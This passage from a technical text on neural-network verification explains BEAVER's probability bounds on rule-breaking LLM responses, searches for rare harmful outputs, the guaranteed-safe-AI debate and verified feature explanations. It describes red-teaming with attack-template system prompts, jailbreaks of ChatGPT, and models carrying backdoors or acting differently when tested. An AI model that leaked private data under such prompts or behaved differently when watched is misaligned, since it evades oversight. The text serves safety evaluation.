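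A high safe share also gives little protection against an attacker who chooses the input. An attacker who finds the violating corner of the square can use it every time, whether it covers 16% of the area or a billionth.

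## Bounding the probability that a language model's response breaks a rule

Given a prompt, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability that a response to a given prompt breaks a rule therefore has an exact value, although nobody can compute it by listing every response.

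*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program of the same name that computes guaranteed bounds on this probability. The program applies the previous section's bounding scheme to the beginnings of responses instead of boxes of inputs.

### The tree of responses

The rule must be a checker, a deterministic program that classifies a finished response as allowed or violating. A simple checker might search the response for email addresses on a list. BEAVER bounds p, the probability that the model's response is allowed.

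The possible responses form a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds one token, and a response is finished when it ends with an end token or reaches a maximum length L. A prefix is an unfinished beginning of a response, and its probability is the chance that the response starts that way. One run of the network on a prefix (a forward pass) gives the probability of every possible next token, so the program can add all the branches directly below that prefix at once.

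At any moment, each leaf of the tree built so far belongs to one of three groups: finished and allowed (A), violating (V) or unresolved (U). Every response passes through exactly one leaf, so the limits take the same form as for boxes:

P(A) ≤ p ≤ P(A) + P(U) = 1 − P(V).

These are anytime bounds, meaning they hold whenever the search stops. Expanding a prefix divides its probability among its branches, so neither limit changes. When the checker judges a leaf, either the lower limit rises or the upper limit falls.

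A response is a single item that a checker can judge directly, so BEAVER never reads the network's weights and doesn't need the straight lines and intervals that the earlier methods compute inside the network.

### An example with three forward passes

Suppose a user asks for a woman's private email address. The rule forbids revealing it, and we require at least 90% of responses to obey. For simplicity, we treat the address as one token.

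| Forward pass | Prefix expanded | New leaves | Limits on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | "Sorry" 0.7, "Her" 0.2, others 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" | ends here 0.63, continues 0.07 | 0.63 to 1 |
| 3 | "Her" | forbidden address 0.16, continues otherwise 0.04 | 0.63 to 0.84 |

After "Sorry", the model ends the response with probability 0.9, and the checker allows a bare "Sorry", so the program adds 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to the lower limit. After "Her", the address follows with probability 0.8, so this branch has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. No later token can undo the violation, so the program can count the whole branch as violating without finishing it.

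The unresolved probability is 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.21. Even if every unresolved response were allowed, p would be only 0.84, so three forward passes are enough to refute the 90% requirement.

A prefix that looks harmless has to stay unresolved until the response ends, because the model can still break the rule later. For example, it can continue "Sorry" with "but her address is".

### Which prefix to expand

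BEAVER always expands the most probable unresolved prefix and stops when none has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that this rule reaches every tolerance in the fewest forward passes among methods that start from the root and expand one prefix per pass.

The proof uses only the fact that adding a token can't raise a prefix's probability. If a method stops without expanding some prefix whose probability is above ε, then that prefix, or a shorter one that it extends, is still an unresolved leaf and also has probability above ε. So every method has to expand every prefix above ε. BEAVER expands only these, because it takes prefixes in decreasing order of probability and stops at the first one that is not above ε.

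The theorem concerns the largest unresolved leaf, not the total unresolved probability. If a prefix with probability 0.3 ends at once while one with probability 0.5 branches in a thousand directions, running the network on the first would resolve more of the total. But there is no way to find this out before running the network.

The theorem also assumes that the checker checks only finished responses. In one of Wadhwa and colleagues' examples, a model answers a request to list files with shell commands, and the rule forbids certain commands, such as the one that deletes files. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER needs eight passes and bounds the probability that the response follows the rule between 0.58 and 0.91, so it can't determine whether the model meets a required probability of 0.9. If the checker also checks prefixes, BEAVER can count a branch as a violation as soon as a forbidden command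 appears. It then needs only five passes, and the upper limit falls to 0.83, which is below the required 0.9.

### How many prefixes can exceed the tolerance

There are more than 10¹⁶⁵ sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, but only a few prefixes can be probable. A response can begin with only one prefix of a given length, so the probabilities of all prefixes of that length add up to at most 1. If k of them each have a probability above ε, then kε < 1, so k < 1/ε. There are L possible lengths from 0 to L − 1, so fewer than L/ε prefixes shorter than L tokens can have a probability above ε.

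For L = 32 and ε = 0.001, this means fewer than 32,000 forward passes, whatever the size of the vocabulary or the network.

The total unresolved probability can still be large, because the tolerance restricts the probability of each leaf but not the number of leaves. If the first token were equally likely to be any of 10,000 words, each would have a probability of 0.0001, and BEAVER with ε = 0.001 would stop after one pass with limits of 0 and 1. In the shell command example, no unresolved leaf has a probability above 0.06 after the eight passes, but their probabilities total 0.33.

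### The experiments

Wadhwa and colleagues first posted their preprint in December 2025. For the third and latest version, they tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks.

In the privacy task, the model sees five names with email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a company's emails, and then a sixth name. A response violates the rule if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the corpus, whether or not it belongs to the person named. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ file that breaks off just before an insecure line, and the checker looks for 64 insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, the model completes a provocative sentence, and a response violates the rule if Detoxify, a trained classifier, scores any prefix at 0.5 or higher. Responses have at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the other two.

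The researchers drew 300 prompts per task. Each combines such a request with a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) designed to make the model misbehave. They call a prompt "risky" if the upper limit on p is below 0.9, "safe" if the lower limit is at least 0.9, and "open" otherwise. Up to one in ten responses to a "safe" prompt may still break the rule.

The baseline draws complete responses at random and adds the exact probability of each new one to the allowed or the violating total. Its bounds are also sound, but drawing the same response again does not tighten them. Both methods could use up to 500 forward passes per prompt for the privacy task and 2,500 for the other tasks. Each row of the table combines the results for all five models, for a total of 1,500 cases.

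| Task | Method | Risky | Safe | Open | Unconverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | BEAVER | 768 | 641 | 91 | 0 |
| Privacy | Sampling | 769 | 635 | 96 | 96 |
| Insecure code | BEAVER | 592 | 214 | 694 | 126 |
| Insecure code | Sampling | 485 | 126 | 889 | 889 |
| Toxicity | BEAVER | 969 | 218 | 313 | 9 |
| Toxicity | Sampling | about 130 | about 200 | 1,172 | 1,172 |

"Unconverged" means the budget ran out before BEAVER reached its tolerance or before the baseline reached a verdict. Most of BEAVER's open cases converged. On code, at least 568 of the 694 open cases had no unresolved leaf above 0.001, but their limits still lay on either side of 0.9. A larger budget wouldn't settle them unless the tolerance were also smaller.

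The models differ much more on toxicity than on code:

| Model | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

One prompt took about two minutes on a graphics processor that handled 32 prompts at a time, and a whole task took less than 25 minutes per model.

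A smaller tolerance settles more cases, but slowly. For Qwen3-4B, Wadhwa and colleagues report these averages per prompt:

| Tolerance | Code: passes | Code: unresolved | Toxicity: passes | Toxicity: unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 39% | 82 | 27% |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 25% | 561 | 22% |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15% | 4,068 | 18% |

For toxicity, each tenfold reduction in the tolerance takes about seven times as many passes and settles only another 4 or 5% of the probability. If that trend continued, bringing the unresolved share below 10% would take roughly 200,000 passes per prompt.

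They also tried other ways of choosing the next prefix. Picking prefixes at random, in proportion to their probability, took 1.4 times as many passes as the main method on code and up to 2.4 times as many on toxicity. Favouring branches where violations had already been found took 1.3 to 1.7 times as many. With the extra passes, this second alternative certified 73 of Qwen3-4B's code prompts as safe instead of 54, but neither alternative changed the number of risky prompts by more than two.

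### Why the gain is large on toxicity and small on code

BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline on toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many on code. On privacy the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, although the baseline needed 13 times as many forward passes.

The toxicity result seems to come mostly from judging prefixes. A toxic prefix has many possible continuations, so any particular 32-token response has a tiny probability, and the baseline lowers the upper limit by only that probability each time it draws a toxic response. BEAVER stops at the first toxic prefix and subtracts the probability of every response that begins with it.

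The average limits fit this explanation. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, the baseline's lower and upper limits are 0.020 and 0.954, and BEAVER's are 0.031 and 0.317. The upper limit, where the shortcut applies, fell by 0.637, while the lower limit rose by only 0.011. The pattern is the same for the other models. A baseline that also cut its samples at the first toxic prefix would be a fairer test of the search order, but Wadhwa and colleagues don't report one.

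On code, the checker usually finds a violation within the first line, and a few completions often account for much of the probability. Random draws also find these completions, so a systematic search adds less.

With a budget of 2,500 passes, ordinary sampling could draw 78 responses of 32 tokens. If at most 10% of a prompt's responses were toxic, fewer than one in 10,000 samples of 78 would contain 20 or more toxic ones. For Gemma-3-12B, which on average gives toxic responses at least 68% of the probability, sampling would therefore almost certainly identify most risky prompts. BEAVER makes the result certain and also shows which prefixes lead to violations.

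### From single prompts to a distribution of prompts

A verdict on one prompt doesn't apply to a paraphrase of it, so Wadhwa and colleagues use sampling to make a claim about many prompts. They generated between 4,096 and 10,000 combinations of request and system prompt for each task, and the 300 test prompts are a random sample of these. From the number of risky prompts in the sample, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole collection. The lower end of a 95% interval is the share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the share at which a count at least as low would have that probability.

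For Llama-3.3-70B on code, BEAVER certified 155 of the 300 prompts as risky, which gives an interval of 45.9% to 57.4%. So, with 95% confidence, at least 45.9% of all the code prompts in the collection are risky. For toxicity, the corresponding lower bounds are 90.3% for Gemma-3-12B and 13.8% for Qwen3-4B.

The upper end limits only the share of prompts that BEAVER would *certify* as risky, and open prompts may be risky too. Llama's sample has 120 open prompts, so the true number of risky ones could be between 155 and 275, or 52% to 92% of the sample.

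As with certified accuracy, each verdict is certain, but the share is a statistical estimate that applies only to the collection the prompts came from. These system prompts were assembled from attack templates, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter a violation.

The same two layers work for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is too long to search, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and bounded the probability that the answer following each chain breaks a rule. When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, the answer was certified risky in only 5.8% and 3.0% of cases for the two models tested. On code, the answer was certified risky after 22% and 49% of the chains whose draft code had passed the checker. In the cases the researchers inspected, the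 draft stopped before the insecure line and the answer added it, so the answer introduced a risk that was missing from the reasoning but did not contradict it.

### Proving that a rare violation exists

At these tolerances, BEAVER cannot detect a violation that occurs once in a million responses, and random sampling would almost never find one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases. If none of n sampled responses is harmful, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of harm runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). The lower limit stays at 0 until a harmful response is sampled, which takes ten million responses on average if the probability of harm is 10⁻⁷.

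Their method builds part of the same tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. This sum can't exceed the true probability, however the program chose where to search, so an unreliable guide can make the limit weak but not wrong. For the guide, they average the network's internal activations over 64 harmful responses and over 64 harmless ones, and take the difference as a "harmful direction". The search then prefers prefixes that are probable and whose activations point that way. (The printed pseudocode has a gap in its last phase. Nothing there removes a harmful response once its probability has been added, so an implementation has to make sure that it counts each response only once.)

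In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, for the ingredients of an explosive. Using 1,000 generated tokens in total, their method gave a lower limit of 6 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of harm. Sampling with the same number of tokens gave a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of about 0.05. Together, the two methods place the true probability between 6 × 10⁻⁷ and about 0.05, a range of almost five orders of magnitude. For a similar request to Microsoft's model Phi-4, the highest lower limit was 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one response in 33 trillion. This proves that a harmful response is possible but is little help in predicting whether anyone will ever see one.

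Whether a response counts as "harmful" here also depends on a crude checker. It flags any response that contains one of three chemical names, even if the list of ingredients is wrong or garbled.

Nazeri and colleagues' search only adds up violations, so it gives no upper limit on harm and can never certify a prompt as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of it and ran it on 50 prompts per task with two models, allowing it as many passes as BEAVER. On code, it certified 12 and 13 prompts as risky for the two models, compared with BEAVER's 19 and 18. On toxicity, it certified 6 and 20, compared with BEAVER's 8 and 47. A prompt counted as risky if more than 10% of responses were violations, but Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer violations. Other researchers estimate the probability of rare outputs without proving a bound.

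*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) applies the same accounting to memorised text, bounding the probability that a model reproduces a given passage almost word for word. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable prefixes at each length, 20 in one example. The total probability of the close copies it finds is a guaranteed lower bound, but the upper bound is typically very loose. In the same example, a test that always picks the most probable next token produces a slightly different text, so it misses the exact passage. But that passage has a probability of 0.143, so about one random response in seven would contain it.

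### What the bounds leave out

BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities. Developers have them for their own models, and anyone can get them for a model with public weights, but outsiders can't run BEAVER on a model they can only reach through a company's interface.

The main results also assume a temperature of 1, at which the program draws tokens with exactly the probabilities the model gives. Many applications use a lower temperature, which makes probable tokens more probable, and exclude unlikely tokens. When Wadhwa and colleagues tried one such setting on Qwen3-4B's code prompts, the number of open prompts fell from 144 to 9 and the average number of passes fell from 1,134 to 305. When the program always picked the most probable token, no prompt stayed open and the number of risky prompts fell from 103 to 85. Developers should therefore verify the setting that users will get, which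 may also require fewer passes.

Long responses are harder to bound. If each token has a probability of 0.8 on average, a prefix falls below 0.001 after 31 tokens, and a complete response of 500 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. No search can check a useful share of such responses one by one. BEAVER can still prove that a violation is likely if it comes early, but it can't certify long responses as safe. In the experiments, a response counts as finished when it reaches the maximum length of 16 or 32 tokens, so "safe" applies only to those tokens.

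Even for short responses, the upper limits on the probability of a violation are far too high for a safety-critical system. To save memory, the program drops the least probable tokens at each step and counts their probability as unresolved, which keeps the limits valid. On code and toxicity, this dropped probability averages about 2%, so at these settings the method usually can't show that violations are rarer than one in 50.

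All of these guarantees concern the checker's verdict, so an insult counts as allowed if Detoxify gives it a low score. The results also depend on the threshold. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts counted as risky for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201.

The software that runs the models returns slightly different probabilities each time, and two identical runs of BEAVER disagreed on 3 to 6 verdicts out of 300. The proofs assume that the probabilities are fixed, so they apply to an idealised model and not exactly to the running program, as with the ACAS Xu networks.

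### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want guarantees that go much further than a rule about 32 tokens. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that, above some level of risk, developers should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee for an AI system, mainly because testing can't provide one. OpenAI and outside experts tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A system might also contain a backdoor that no feasible test would reveal, or recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The paper compares today's AI with the bridges of the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within ten years. After engineers understood the theory better, fewer than 0.4% failed per decade.

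Their proposal has three parts: a specification of acceptable effects, a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in that model. They rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to check). At level 8, the verifier can stop at any time and report how much it hasn't covered. At level 9, it gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure.

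For a single prompt and a given checker, BEAVER meets the description of level 9, since 1 − P(A) is a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. It also reports how much is unresolved. But it has no model of the world. Its rules concern text, so its proofs don't cover what happens after somebody reads a leaked address or runs an insecure program.

Critics think the proposal fails at the world model. A proof holds for symbols and equations, and nobody has equations for a human body or a society that are accurate enough to prove an action harmless. They point out that self-driving cars still don't come with a proof that they won't crash, despite years of work on formal methods. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker says that the biology such proofs require would take something like a thousand years of progress, and notes that the function of about 40% of human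 RNA is unknown.

The strength of this objection depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as a near-term project, DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain" means a fixed list, the machine only has to compare sequences, much as the privacy checker compares email addresses, and the proof needs no biology. But an attacker could then order a harmful sequence that isn't on the list. Against a capable adversary, people would want a guarantee that no possible sequence can cause harm, and proving that does require the missing biology.

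Defenders reply that the past is a poor guide, because proofs have been hard to produce and AI could make them much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training a system that interacts only with a theorem prover and never acts in the outside world. Nobody would have to trust that system or understand its proofs, since a program of a few hundred lines could check them. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a way to avoid verifying the network at all. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that does the same, and the researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example, but concludes from it that the law could require quantitative safety bounds for AI with human-level general abilities, as it does for drugs.

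The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software too, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on the safety of general AI systems. One reason is that developers who built only verified programs couldn't compete with those who built general systems. The two positions are compatible for small components. Chip designers already prove small blocks correct and test the whole chip with random simulations.

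BEAVER's results help narrow this dispute by showing that model size isn't the main obstacle. Llama-3.3-70B needed an average of 511 forward passes per toxicity prompt and Qwen3-4B needed 560, although Llama has more than 17 times as many parameters. A company could already run the same search on its largest model, but the search would cover only the first few dozen tokens of a reply, whereas the most capable systems now write thousands of tokens and act through tools. When such a system opens a web page or runs a program, the next part of its input comes from outside, and the model's probabilities don't measure how likely each result is. To continue the tree past that point, the verifier would need the world model that the two sides disagree about.

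## Explaining a prediction by features that guarantee it

The robustness proofs for image classifiers let every pixel vary at once. When such a proof fails, we can hold some pixels fixed and ask whether that guarantees the label. A set of inputs is a kind of explanation if fixing it guarantees the label whatever values the other inputs take. The most widely used explanation methods, which work with features such as pixels, words or a person's age, don't offer this guarantee.

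### What the usual methods measure

A saliency map typically scores each feature by its gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes when that feature changes slightly. If a feature acts only through a ReLU unit that is off, its gradient is zero, even if a larger change would turn the unit on and flip the label.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, runs the network on many random variations of the input. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as scores. The scores therefore describe the linear model, which may behave differently from the network.

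SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. If we reveal the features' values one at a time, each new value changes the output we expect. A feature's score is the average change it causes over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output.

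Features that score highly under any of these methods may not determine the prediction, even together. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) illustrates the danger with the example of a model that diagnoses skin diseases. If an explanation lists only the patient's lesions, but patients with similar lesions and different skin tones get different diagnoses, the explanation is wrong and may hide a bias.

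Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for a set of features that almost always determines the prediction. It holds those features fixed, varies the rest at random, and accepts the set if the samples show, with a chosen confidence, that the label stays the same in at least, say, 95% of cases. The guarantee is statistical and depends on how the method varies the other features.

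### Sufficient explanations

A sufficient explanation replaces the 95% with "always", over a stated range. Take an input x, a network that gives it the label f(x), and a range ε. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that equals x on S and differs from x by at most ε in each other feature.

The set of all features always meets this definition, and the empty set meets it exactly when the network is locally robust at x. Smaller sets are more informative, so researchers look for a minimal explanation, from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

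A minimal explanation may not be the smallest one. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" if c = 1 or if a and b are both 1, and the input has a = b = c = 1. Then {c} and {a, b} are both minimal explanations, but {c} is smaller.

### The case against feature scores

João Marques-Silva and co-authors use these sets to test feature scores. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score, give a relevant one a score of zero, and rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

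All three can happen with two features. Suppose a program computes a grade from two yes/no features, p and q. If p = 1, the grade is 1 whatever q is. If p = 0, the grade is 4 when q = 0 and 0 when q = 1. All four combinations of p and q are equally likely, and we want to explain the grade of 1 for p = q = 1.

| What we know | Expected grade |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1.5 |
| p = 1 | 1 |
| q = 1 | 0.5 |
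| p = 1 and q = 1 | 1 |

Learning p first lowers the expected grade by 0.5, and learning p after q raises the expected grade by 0.5. The score for p is the average of these changes, 0, although p alone guarantees the grade. Learning q first lowers the expected grade by 1, and learning q after p changes nothing, so q gets a score of −0.5, although q is irrelevant.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones even when every input and output is 0 or 1, for any number of variables, so the problem in the example doesn't depend on averaging numerical grades. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports misleading rankings on publicly available classifiers, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output can't change abruptly.

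In SHAP's defense, its scores are meant to divide up the gap between this output and the average output, here 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and in the example they do so correctly under SHAP's own rules. Those rules don't guarantee that a high-scoring feature fixes the prediction. But this also means that a user can't take a score of zero as evidence that a feature doesn't matter. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* predicts that the scores will mislead decision makers in this way.

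Programs can rarely compute exact Shapley values for large models, so they approximate them. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that if the exact values are misleading, a tool that approximates them can't be trusted to avoid misleading rankings. It also cites experiments that found little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and SHAP's results. If so, a theorem about exact values doesn't predict SHAP's errors, but SHAP's scores also lack the properties that justify using Shapley values.

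SHAP's drawbacks may not come from the Shapley formula itself. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests other measures based on the Shapley value that could avoid them. For example, we could give a set of features the value 1 if it is a sufficient explanation and 0 otherwise, and divide up that value instead of the expected output. In the grading example, p would get a score of 1 and q a score of 0.

### How VeriX finds an explanation

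VeriX is Wu and colleagues' method for finding a minimal explanation with a neural network verifier:

1. Hold all features fixed and choose an order in which to test them.
2. Take the next feature. Ask the verifier whether the label can change if this feature and all those already freed vary within the range.
3. If the verifier proves that the label can't change, free the feature. If it finds a counterexample, keep the feature fixed.
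4. Continue until every feature has had its turn. The features still fixed are the explanation.

VeriX needs to test each feature only once. When it keeps a feature, it has found a counterexample, which is an input that gets a different label and differs from the original only in that feature and those already freed. Freeing more features later can't remove this input from the range, so the counterexample stays valid. It also shows the user how the prediction could have been different.

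For example, suppose we add a third input c to the two-unit network from the first section, where y = h1 + h2 = |a − b|. The score is s = 1.5c − y, and the label is positive when s is above 0. The input is a = b = c = 1, so s = 1.5, and each freed feature can take any value from 0 to 1.

| May this feature vary too? | Exact checker | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| a | s ≥ 0.5, free a | s ≥ 0.5, free a |
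| b | s ≥ 0.5, free b | s ≥ −0.5, "unknown", keep b |
| c | s = −1 at a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, keep c | s ≥ −1, "unknown", keep c |
| Explanation | {c} | {b, c} |

The exact checker uses the fact that |a − b| never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic also finds y ≤ 1 while b is fixed, but once both a and b vary, it only gives y ≤ 2, as in the first section.

SHAP also ranks c first here. If the output is 1 for a positive label and 0 otherwise, and all three inputs are uniform, the exact scores are 0.185 for c and 0.019 each for a and b. But a reader couldn't tell from the nonzero scores of a and b that neither can affect the label once c = 1.

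On images, the explanations often include pixels that a person would ignore. For a handwritten "2", VeriX keeps part of the black background as well as part of the white stroke, because turning some of those background pixels white could change the digit into a "0" or a "3".

### Why "unknown" is safe but costly

Both explanations in the table guarantee the positive label, but {b, c} isn't minimal. VeriX frees a feature only after a proof, so an "unknown" result can leave an unnecessary feature in the explanation, but the explanation still guarantees the label. If VeriX also freed features on "unknown" results, that guarantee would be lost.

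An explanation can still be minimal when the checker answers "unknown". In the "c, or both a and b" classifier, suppose VeriX tests a, then c, then b. With an exact checker, it returns {c}. If the checker answers "unknown" for a, VeriX keeps a, so it can free c but must then keep b. It returns {a, b}, which is also minimal.

To measure the effect of using an incomplete verifier, Wu and colleagues ran VeriX with Marabou, which is complete, and with DeepPoly, which is incomplete and propagates bounds without splitting. They let each pixel vary by 5% of the full range in handwritten digits from MNIST and by 0.5% in traffic signs from GTSRB.

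| Images | Order of pixels | Complete verifier | Incomplete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | by sensitivity | 181 pixels, 175 s | 331 pixels, 106 s |
| MNIST | random | 294 pixels, 157 s | 467 pixels, 100 s |
| GTSRB | by sensitivity | 357 pixels, 854 s | 385 pixels, 858 s |
| GTSRB | random | 384 pixels, 814 s | 400 pixels, 816 s |

With the sensitivity order, the incomplete verifier made the MNIST explanations 83% larger and took 39% less time. On GTSRB it made them only 8% larger, but it was slightly slower. Wu and colleagues attribute the small difference in size to the narrow range, where simple bounds are often enough. The complete verifier had a limit of 300 seconds per question, so even its explanations aren't minimal if any question timed out.

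The order in which features are tested matters because each freed feature makes the later questions harder. Wu and colleagues change each pixel alone, measure how much the network's confidence falls, and test the least sensitive pixels first. SHAP scores can also be used to set the order. Poor scores can make the explanation larger but not incorrect. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reports explanations averaging 153 pixels with the sensitivity order, 176 with an order based on Shapley values and 231 with the original pixel order.

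### Testing Anchors against the stricter standard

Wu and colleagues also tested explanations from Anchors by keeping the chosen pixels of each picture and replacing the rest with parts of other pictures. The predicted label never changed over 10 replacements for 85% of the MNIST explanations, but this share fell to 37% over 1,000 replacements. On GTSRB, it fell from 72% to 15%.

This decline is consistent with Anchors' own guarantee. If exactly 95% of variations keep the label, there is a 60% chance that ten random ones all keep it, and almost no chance that a thousand do. VeriX did not pass the same test. Its proofs cover changes of at most 5% to each free pixel, while these replacements can turn a black pixel white.

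Bassan and colleagues compared the methods more fairly by checking whether each explanation guaranteed the label within the same small range. On 100 images per collection, the explanations from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of images on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. SIS, another method based on sampling, reached 22%, 6% and 0%. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the verified explanations took between two minutes and almost three hours.

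### Answering hundreds of questions faster

An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so VeriX has to run 784 verification queries. Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each query takes by running it on a smaller network. They remove a group of units and replace their contribution to the next layer with a range guaranteed to contain it. The smaller network therefore returns a range of scores that contains the original network's score. If a set of features guarantees the label for the smaller network, it also guarantees the label for the original.

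In the three-input example, we could remove h1 and h2 and use only their ranges. The ranges are enough to free a, because h1 is 0 and h2 lies between 0 and 1 when only a varies. When b varies too, both ranges run from 0 to 1 and s could be as low as −0.5. Bassan and colleagues' program then looks for an input on which the smaller network fails and runs the original network on it. If the original network's label changes, the program keeps the feature. If not, it restores some of the removed units and tries again. Here, restoring both units lets an exact checker free b.

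The program starts with 10% of the units and adds 10% at a time. Compared with testing the full network from the start, it cut the average time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB. Bassan and colleagues prove that the result is minimal, but the proof assumes that the verifier always reaches an answer on the full network.

The search also gives a valid result whenever it stops, because the features it hasn't yet freed are always a sufficient explanation. With a 100-second limit on MNIST, the new method reduced the explanation to 204 pixels on average, and the standard method reduced it to 409.

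*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a program that saves time by reusing work between questions. FaVeX first tries to free many features at once and halves the group whenever the proof fails. After the first failure on a single feature, it tests the rest one by one. To find a counterexample, it starts from the most promising input of the previous search and varies only the new feature.

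FaVeX also reuses the splits from earlier branch-and-bound searches. It starts from the old division into parts and computes new bounds for each part. It can't reuse the old proofs, because each new question allows more inputs than the last.

FaVeX was up to 13 times as fast as an earlier method that also tests features in groups on networks with 20 ReLUs, and up to 16 times as fast on networks with 100 ReLUs, where the average time for traffic signs fell from 477 to 30 seconds. Most of the gain came from the quicker search for counterexamples. On networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs, FaVeX was less than twice as fast as testing the features one by one, and reusing splits didn't help.

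### Separating "needed" from "not settled"

On the network with 230,000 ReLUs, the standard procedure took four hours per MNIST picture and kept 452 pixels on average. It found no counterexamples, so every pixel was kept because the verifier ran out of time. The explanations were sound, but they gave no evidence that any particular pixel mattered.

De Palma and colleagues therefore divide the features into invariants (which the verifier has freed), counterfactuals (for which it found a counterexample) and unknowns. They also let the unknowns vary in all later questions, which makes counterexamples easier to find and saves time on hopeless proofs. On average, over only three pictures, the new procedure took 74 minutes per picture and kept 457 pixels, 207 of them counterfactuals and 249 unknowns.

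The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns, since the counterfactuals alone do not guarantee the label. Together they guarantee it because the verifier proved that the invariants can all vary without changing the label.

A counterfactual isn't necessarily a feature that the explanation needs, either. The counterexample may also change some unknowns, and the label may flip because of those changes. In De Palma and colleagues' example, a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine measurements, the standard procedure proved that measurement 8 could vary together with measurements 1 to 5. The new procedure also let measurement 7, an unknown, vary, found a counterexample, and listed measurement 8 as a counterfactual. This conflicts with the paper's formal definition, which requires that the verifier cannot free any of the kept features by adding it to the invariants.

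### How far the other features may move

The size of an explanation depends heavily on the range. In Bassan and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels at ε = 0.007 to 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these ranges are about two to three brightness steps. The label therefore can't change when the freed pixels all become slightly lighter or darker, but it may change if one of them turns from black to white.

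The CIFAR-10 experiment used ε = 0.001 because the network was not very robust. On the same scale, this is about a quarter of a brightness step, so the range contains no ordinary digital picture except the original. The proof is correct, but it does not apply to any other photograph.

De Palma and colleagues allowed changes of a quarter of the full range on MNIST, which is much more meaningful. They could do so on large networks partly because those networks were trained specifically for provable robustness. Their results don't show that the method would work as well on ordinary networks of the same size.

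Wu and colleagues suggest showing the explanations for several ranges in one picture. For a handwritten "0", every pixel is free at a range of 1%. As the range widens, the explanation grows. The pixels that are fixed even at the smaller ranges roughly trace the digit.

### Finding the smallest explanation

VeriX needs one question per feature because it only looks for a minimal explanation. Finding the smallest one can be much harder, because the number of minimal explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a classifier takes 20 features, each 0 or 1, and returns "yes" if at least ten of them are 1. If all 20 are 1, any ten of them form a minimal explanation, so there are 184,756 minimal explanations. These are all the same size, but in general the sizes can differ, and a program would have to search for the smallest.

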